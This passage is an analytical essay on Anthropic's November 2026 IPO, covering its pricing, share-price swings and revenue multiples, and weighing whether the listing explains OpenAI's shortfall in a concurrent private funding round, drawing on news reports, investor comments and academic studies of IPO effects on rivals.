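Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it set the price at $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). It sold about 980 million shares, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, 26% more than the original offering would have raised at $78 a share. About $2 billion of that went to the seven co-founders, who each sold nearly 3.4 million shares.

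Reports that Anthropic raised more than $100 billion include other sales. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price, which brought the total to $107.3 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The total then rose to $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The extra $12.2 billion came from the greenshoe, an option that lets the banks running an IPO sell additional shares, usually up to 15% more than planned.

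Nvidia and Microsoft, both OpenAI shareholders, were among the buyers in the private sale, which was larger than the whole round OpenAI was trying to complete. There is no public evidence that either company would otherwise have put the money into OpenAI, but some of OpenAI's richest backers were still willing to buy AI shares.

The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis. In October, the company had reportedly hoped for up to $2 trillion. The table shows how the share price moved after trading began, with valuations scaled from the $1.5 trillion figure.

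| 2026 | Share price | Compared with $83 | Fully diluted valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% | about $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | about $1.76 trillion |
| 24 November, low | $75.61 | −9% | about $1.37 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% | about $1.48 trillion |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | +11% | about $1.66 trillion |

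On the first morning, the Associated Press's *Wall Street rallies toward its first gain in 6 days* (2026) credited excitement about Anthropic with lifting other AI shares. By the close, the main US indexes had fallen to seven-month lows on worries about AI. This reversal is a reason for some skepticism about same-day explanations of market moves, including those for 26 October.

Anthropic's shares dropped more than 10% the next day as selling spread among AI shares. On 23 November they fell while other AI shares rose, and *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) gives the company's governance and the supply of its shares as possible reasons. Their drop below the $83 offering price on 24 November had no clear cause, according to *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026). *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi,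 2026) gives that day's low and closing price. The shares then gained 11% on 4 December alone, according to *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026), so they must have closed slightly below the offering price the day before.

Anthropic's IPO suggests that a weak market doesn't fully explain OpenAI's shortfall. Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares, at a price above the planned range, just before the market hit a seven-month low. However, IPO buyers could sell within a day, while OpenAI's investors could not. Anyone who received shares at $83 and sold at the first close made 17%. Some of the demand may have come from people who wanted a quick profit and had no strong view of Anthropic's future.

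Anthropic's share price was a new but unstable benchmark for investors still considering OpenAI's round. Its high over the first four days of trading, $115, was about 50% above its low. OpenAI's valuation stayed fixed at $1.25 trillion, so it could have looked low compared with Anthropic's on a Thursday and high by the following Tuesday.

### Revenue multiples

Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion at the offering price, and about 26 times at the first close. OpenAI's round valued it at 25 times its September run rate of $50 billion. On these figures, investors paid about the same for each dollar of revenue at both companies.

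The calculation uses a whole quarter for Anthropic but the latest month for OpenAI, which makes OpenAI look cheaper because its revenue was rising quickly. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion at the end of October. The table uses the same period for both companies and shows the effect of partner sales.

| Revenue measure | OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | Anthropic at $1.5 trillion |
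| --- | --- | --- |
| Run rate at end of September, own methods | 25 | 21 |
| Third quarter annualized, own methods | 31 | 22 |
| Third quarter annualized, without partners' share | 31 | 24 |
| Third quarter annualized, with partners' share | about 22 | 22 |

OpenAI was more expensive on every measure except the last, which rests on its own adjustment for partner sales.

The $50 billion run rate looks plausible. According to Wheatley, OpenAI told investors that its run rate had grown 77% during the third quarter, which implies a run rate of about $28 billion at the end of June. If monthly revenue grew steadily between those two levels, the quarter's total would be about $10.5 billion, close to the $10 billion that OpenAI later reported.

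On 30 October, investors did not yet have Anthropic's offering price or OpenAI's third-quarter results. Anthropic had told some of them that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion annualized. The valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion under discussion that week was 22 to 25 times that annualized revenue, and a valuation of $2 trillion would have been 30 times. Investors who had only the S-1 would have annualized second-quarter revenue instead and got a multiple of at least 32.

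OpenAI's multiple of 25 was therefore not unusual that week. An investor who turned away from OpenAI after comparing the two companies must have had another reason, most likely the losses.

Revenue multiples are a useful shortcut for comparing companies that expect to keep a similar share of their revenue as profit. But companies whose losses differ as much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's can have the same multiple and still be very different investments.

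Suppose two companies each have $50 billion of revenue and a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The first covers its own costs, while the second needs another $278 billion before it can. If the second raises that money by selling shares at today's valuation, its existing shareholders will end up with about 82% of the company. For them to do as well as the first company's shareholders, their company would have to become worth 22% more than the first. In effect, they are paying about 31 times revenue rather than 25.

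The penalty would be smaller if OpenAI's valuation rose before it raised most of the money, or if lenders provided some of it. Heavy spending may also produce faster growth, which would justify a higher multiple. But investors have to believe in that growth to pay as much for a dollar of OpenAI's revenue as for a dollar of Anthropic's.

### Research on how IPOs affect competitors

Economists usually measure the effect of an IPO on competitors with an event study. They first estimate how a competitor's shares normally move with the market, using several months of trading before the event. They then calculate how far the shares departed from that pattern around the event:

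abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. For example, if Broadcom's β were 1.5 and its α zero, its expected gain on 27 October, when the Nasdaq rose 1.2%, would be 1.8%. Broadcom actually rose 4%, so its abnormal return would be 2.2%.

One company's abnormal return could have many causes, so researchers add up abnormal returns over a few days and average them across many competitors and IPOs. Unrelated news then tends to cancel out.

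*The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) studied listed companies when another company in their industry completed or withdrew an IPO. The listed companies' share prices fell on average after completed IPOs and rose after withdrawals. Their operating performance also got worse in the years after a competitor's IPO.

Competitors' shares rose when a company withdrew its IPO, which suggests investors were relieved that the company had failed to gain an advantage. If an IPO affected competitors only by revealing how much investors like the industry, their shares should have fallen, because a withdrawal suggests that investors are not interested.

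Hsu, Reed and Rocholl attributed the advantage to easier access to money, the endorsement of the banks that sell the shares, and the new company's knowledge and research. All three could apply to Anthropic, whose models come from expensive research. The money may matter less than usual, since Anthropic already had $131.7 billion before the IPO, but raising almost as much again could let it outspend OpenAI on computing.

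*Does an Industry Effect Exist for Initial Public Offerings?* (Akhigbe, Borde and Whyte, 2003), however, found no significant average reaction in competitors' share prices, because good news about the industry and fear of a stronger competitor offset each other. The gains in AI shares on 26 and 27 October could therefore reflect good news about the industry even if OpenAI was harmed.

In *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?*, Spiegel and Tookes (2020) built a model of competition within an industry to study why competitors decline after an IPO. They attributed most of the decline to changes affecting the whole industry rather than to the newly listed company taking business from the others. Companies may choose to list just before such changes. If AI models are becoming cheaper and easier to substitute for one another, for instance, OpenAI's profits could suffer with or without Anthropic's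 IPO.

A large IPO can also depress similar shares by competing for investors' money. *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (Braun and Larrain, 2009) studied 254 IPOs in emerging markets and found that shares that tended to move with the new one fell relative to others in the month of the offering. The effect was stronger for bigger IPOs. US markets are much deeper, but Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever, and Meta was planning to sell $35 billion of shares at about the same time.

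These studies are more relevant to why OpenAI struggled in November to raise the last $5 billion to $9 billion than to why it cut its target in October. The main results of Hsu, Reed and Rocholl concern completed IPOs, and Anthropic completed its IPO almost three weeks after OpenAI cut its target.

### Resale prices of OpenAI shares

Researchers can't run an event study on OpenAI itself, because it has no daily share price from which to calculate an abnormal return. Even with a daily price, a single IPO would provide only one observation, in a week that also included Alphabet's results and a Federal Reserve meeting.

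Prices from private resales, in which employees and early investors sell their shares to other investors before a company lists, could fill part of this gap. The company may organize the sale itself, as OpenAI did in October 2025, when current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The price in such a sale is negotiated, like the valuation in a funding round, so it is a poor measure of week-to-week changes in demand.

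Brokers and online marketplaces also match individual buyers and sellers, and the prices they quote can change daily. If, before 26 October, buyers were already offering less than the price in OpenAI's round, that would suggest their doubts predated Anthropic's S-1. If the discount appeared only afterward, and no similar discount appeared for other private AI companies, there would be a stronger case that the filing had an effect.

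These prices are easy to misread. A quote may be only what a seller hopes to get. Trades are often small, and the company can usually block a transfer, so a buyer may demand a discount for the risk that the deal will fail. Many buyers get a stake in a fund that holds the shares and charges its own fees. If the fund charges 5% at the start, a buyer who thinks the shares are fairly priced in the round will offer about 5% less than the round's price, which an analyst could easily mistake for doubt about OpenAI.

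Informal prices can still contain information. Grey markets, where people bet on a share's price before trading begins, implied a 27% gain for Anthropic. The shares opened 34% above the offering price and closed 17% above it, so the forecast was roughly right for the first day. Three trading days later, the shares were below the offering price.

Altman told the news site Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If that were true of OpenAI's shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation, resale buyers should have been willing to pay more than the round's price, and OpenAI should have had little trouble selling the shares it was still offering.

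## What investors and advisers said

On 1 December, while OpenAI's round was still open, the Financial Times reported why investors were holding back. It cited six people familiar with the fundraising, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). The critics it quoted were anonymous and did not all give the same reason.

### The complaints of 1 December

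Landymore reported that an investor in both companies said "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". The remark is more credible coming from someone who owns OpenAI shares and so has little reason to talk them down, though a much larger stake in Anthropic could change that incentive. It is also vague, since Anthropic's IPO could have hurt OpenAI by absorbing investors' money, setting a lower price for AI companies than people had hoped for, or drawing attention to Anthropic's better accounts.

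Other investors complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was using up cash too quickly. Both complaints had grounds before Anthropic published its S-1, since OpenAI had already given two very different revenue figures for September and forecast years of heavy cash use. The S-1 may still have strengthened the complaint about opacity, because an investor who has just read one company's full accounts is more likely to notice how little the other has disclosed.

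The newspaper ranked OpenAI's ability to raise cash second among the concerns, after its valuation, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Each report that the round is short of money can add to this worry by giving the next investor a reason to wait.

Another investor blamed the market, saying that "air has come out of the bubble". Two more thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved. Singh reports in *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* that Nvidia fell about 14% and AMD about 13% on the day after Anthropic's debut, both more than Anthropic. Landymore also mentions fears of stricter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections, another factor that doesn't depend on what was in the S-1.

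A financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients had shown interest in OpenAI's funding round. Individuals had invested in its March round, so this could be a real drop in interest. But the adviser may have only a few such clients, and by December they could buy Anthropic's shares through an ordinary broker instead.

The same adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. If that is right, some of the $11 billion from the first close came from shareholders pressured to support the company, and the sum overstates how attractive they found the price. But the adviser, who works with wealthy individuals, may know about those conversations only secondhand.

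### Reasons given before Anthropic listed

Some investors were comparing OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic long before October. In April, one of OpenAI's early backers told the Financial Times that the company had become "deeply unfocused", according to The Week's *Is ChatGPT’s AI crown slipping?* (2026). The concern was that OpenAI was attempting too much and could fall behind in several markets at once. Anthropic's annualized revenue had meanwhile risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. Such private doubts had not stopped investors from promising OpenAI a record $122 billion in a round that closed only two weeks earlier.

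By 24 October, two days before the public filing, the press also knew about the $80.7 billion net loss in Anthropic's draft. In *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss*, Ishtiaque (2026) treated that loss and OpenAI's lower valuation as signs of strain in the same boom, which would make Anthropic's accounts bad news for both companies.

In the week of the filing, the reported reasons for OpenAI's shortfall were mostly about the market. Some investors had cut their commitments as AI shares fell, Dina reported from the Financial Times. The Wall Street Journal blamed cooler interest in AI, greater caution and a sell-off after weak results from Google, Amazon and Intel, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026).

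The table sorts the reported reasons by the four explanations and by when they became public.

| Explanation | Before 26 October | 26–31 October | After Anthropic listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with Anthropic's accounts | investors asked for revenue calculated by Anthropic's method | no investor statement found | journalists and a commentator compared operating losses |
| Competition from Anthropic's IPO | none found | OpenAI wanted to finish first | possibly the "biggest loser" remark |
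| OpenAI's own business and finances | "deeply unfocused"; resistance to a $1.4 trillion valuation | no investor statement found | opaque finances and heavy cash use |
| Falling AI shares | none found | investors cut commitments as shares fell | "air has come out of the bubble" |

No investor appears to have told reporters in the week of the filing that Anthropic's accounts had changed their mind about OpenAI's round. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that the Journal compared the two companies' revenue in its report on the round, but the comparison seems to have been the newspaper's own. The lack of such statements from investors is only weak evidence that the filing had no effect, because funds rarely explain publicly why they turned down a deal, and blaming a falling market is more tactful than citing a competitor's better accounts.

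### How an IPO competes with a private round

Many funds limit how much they hold in one industry. Suppose a fund with $100 billion of assets can put up to 15% into AI companies and already holds $13 billion of AI shares. It can buy only $2 billion more, so if it wants $1.5 billion of shares in each of OpenAI and Anthropic in late October, it can't buy the full amount of both.

Given the dates, waiting was the better choice for the fund. OpenAI wanted signatures by 30 October, but Anthropic would not allocate its shares until 18 November, so the fund could not know in advance how much of its $2 billion Anthropic's allocation would use. If it signed with OpenAI first, it would have only $500 million left for Anthropic. If it waited and Anthropic allocated it just $500 million of shares, it could still put the other $1.5 billion into OpenAI, provided the round was still open and the price had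 not gone up. OpenAI's round stayed open at a fixed price, so waiting turned out to have little downside.

A fund that already owned Anthropic shares could reach its limit on AI investments without buying anything. If its stake rose in value from $2 billion to $3 billion as the IPO approached, the extra $1 billion would count towards that limit. The fund might be unable to reduce its stake, because early shareholders often have to agree not to sell for several months after an IPO.

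Shares from an IPO are also easier to resell than OpenAI's, which a buyer would probably have to hold until after its listing in 2027. This matters most to funds whose clients can withdraw money at short notice. US mutual funds, for example, can't buy more hard-to-sell assets once these make up 15% of the fund. Other investors may want a discount for the wait. An investor who thought OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion but wanted 10% off would have paid a price based on $1.125 trillion.

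OpenAI seems to have expected this competition, since it wanted to close the round partly to get ahead of Anthropic's listing, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI seeks $20 billion after cutting funding target, FT says*. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, had told staff in August that Anthropic might go public as early as September, adding, "That's OK, we are running our own race".

OpenAI's deadline of 30 October fits a worry about competing with Anthropic's IPO for investors' money better than a worry about being compared with Anthropic's accounts. The deadline was almost three weeks before the IPO but four days after Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. If OpenAI had mainly feared the comparison, closing the round before the S-1 came out would have made more sense, although OpenAI may not have known when Anthropic would publish it.

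If competition for investors' money were the main problem, OpenAI's fundraising should have become easier once Anthropic had allocated its shares. OpenAI's round was still short of its target on 1 December. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because just 12 days had passed since the listing, including the Thanksgiving holiday. Investors could also still buy Anthropic's shares on the market, at times for less than the IPO price.

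### Whether Anthropic's IPO was too strong or too weak

The Financial Times suggested that OpenAI's price became harder to defend because Anthropic's IPO price fell short of the $2 trillion valuation first expected. This is nearly the opposite of the competition argument, which implies that a bigger, more popular Anthropic IPO was worse for OpenAI.

Anthropic's lower IPO price weakened OpenAI's case for the valuation it was seeking. At $2 trillion, Anthropic would have sold for about 29.5 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The same multiple would have valued OpenAI, which had $40 billion of annualized revenue for that quarter, at $1.18 trillion, close to what it was asking. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's multiple was about 22, which would value OpenAI at only about $885 billion. OpenAI could answer that its revenue by September was well above the quarter's average.

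Pejic (2026), who writes books about technology investing, similarly argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that a wild and lasting rally in Anthropic's shares would have shown that the market could absorb another, more speculative AI company. Anthropic's actual debut was more ordinary and gave investors a cautious reference point.

Pejic is one of the few named commentators who based the comparison on Anthropic's accounts. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, and Pejic asks why anyone would choose OpenAI without a very large discount. Pejic predicts a "down-round trap", in which OpenAI would need money from the public market but could raise it only by selling shares for less than private investors had paid. The low price would bring in less cash and damage the company's reputation as a leader in AI.

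The point about losses is strong, but the third-quarter figures came out too late to explain why investors held back in October. Pejic also argues that OpenAI made a mistake by putting consumers ahead of businesses. Pejic says Anthropic gets 55% of what companies spend on access to AI models through programming interfaces, nearly double OpenAI's share. That figure comes from the venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

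### How much unnamed speakers can prove

Accounts from several people close to a deal are fairly good evidence for a simple fact, such as that about $11 billion had come in. They can also show that at least one investor held an opinion, but not how many others shared it. Six people are a small sample of those who considered the round, and reporters tend to quote the most striking remarks.

Some of the people quoted may have stood to gain from what they said. For example, a fund still negotiating with OpenAI would benefit if the company believed it had to lower its price. The Financial Times reported that one critic owned stakes in both companies, but it gave much less information about the two investors who expected a lower listing price.

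Hindsight may also have affected these accounts, because by 1 December the speakers knew Anthropic's IPO price, how its shares had traded and how much OpenAI had lost in the third quarter. An investor who cut a commitment in October because of falling markets could sincerely remember worrying about OpenAI's losses all along. A fund's internal memo from the last week of October would be far better evidence, especially if the fund had reduced its planned investment between 22 and 30 October.

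Anonymous investors had also been too pessimistic about Anthropic. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, had to brief major investors to calm their concerns about slowing growth, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. In early November, several Anthropic shareholders told The Wall Street Journal that a $1.5 trillion valuation was unrealistic, and one suggested closer to $1 trillion, Deutscher reported. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, though the shareholders may still prove right about what the company is worth.

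### The case for buying

The funds that planned to buy OpenAI's shares said little in public. MGX, Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the round in October, so their reasons have to be inferred from what OpenAI told them and what they stood to gain as existing shareholders or business partners.

OpenAI's main argument was growth. It told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue had risen more than 70% during the third quarter and that it had nearly 100 million paying customers, about one in twelve of its weekly users. Brockman, its president, admitted that growth had been slow in the first half of the year but said it picked up after the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June.

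OpenAI also told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times the $35 billion it expected for 2026. It would need to grow by about 30% every quarter through the end of 2027 to reach that. This rate is between its growth rates for the second and third quarters of 2026, so the forecast is ambitious but not absurd. If the forecast is right, investors would be paying 12 times the next year's revenue, which makes the $1.25 trillion valuation look much less extreme. The complaint about cash would still apply, because OpenAI could meet the forecast and still lose a great deal of money.

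OpenAI's executives disputed that the round was in trouble. At a Semafor event on 16 November, Friar called it unplanned, according to Dina's *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Friar said it began when investors contacted the company after a well-known publication wrongly reported that OpenAI was raising money. Altman, the chief executive, said investors were bullish on AI and journalists were the skeptics.

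Some evidence supports Friar's version. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were thought to have approached OpenAI first, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*. But *OpenAI's Next Round* says that The Information and other outlets had reported early talks in September, which makes it less likely that the round began with a single mistaken story. Even a round that began by accident can run short of buyers once the company has set a target and a deadline. Friar and Altman were also speaking while OpenAI still had up to $9 billion of shares to sell, and admitting to weak demand could have made those shares harder to sell.

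Friar said Anthropic's listing was good for the industry and for OpenAI. It could help by getting large funds used to owning AI developers and giving them a way to value one. This would mostly benefit OpenAI's IPO in 2027 and do little for its private round, which was already competing with Anthropic for buyers.

The Financial Times's Due Diligence newsletter, quoted by The News International, said it was too soon to conclude that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, since the two companies had "only recently traded places". OpenAI still had the higher valuation in May, and its growth had caught up with Anthropic's by the third quarter. This doesn't contradict the "biggest loser" remark, because OpenAI could suffer from Anthropic's IPO in November and still overtake Anthropic a year later.

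The newsletter suspected that OpenAI was afraid of becoming the Lyft to Anthropic's Uber. When someone at the Semafor event raised the comparison, Altman said it was "not a worry". Lyft listed before Uber in 2019 and later fell far behind it, which gives OpenAI some encouragement about listing second.
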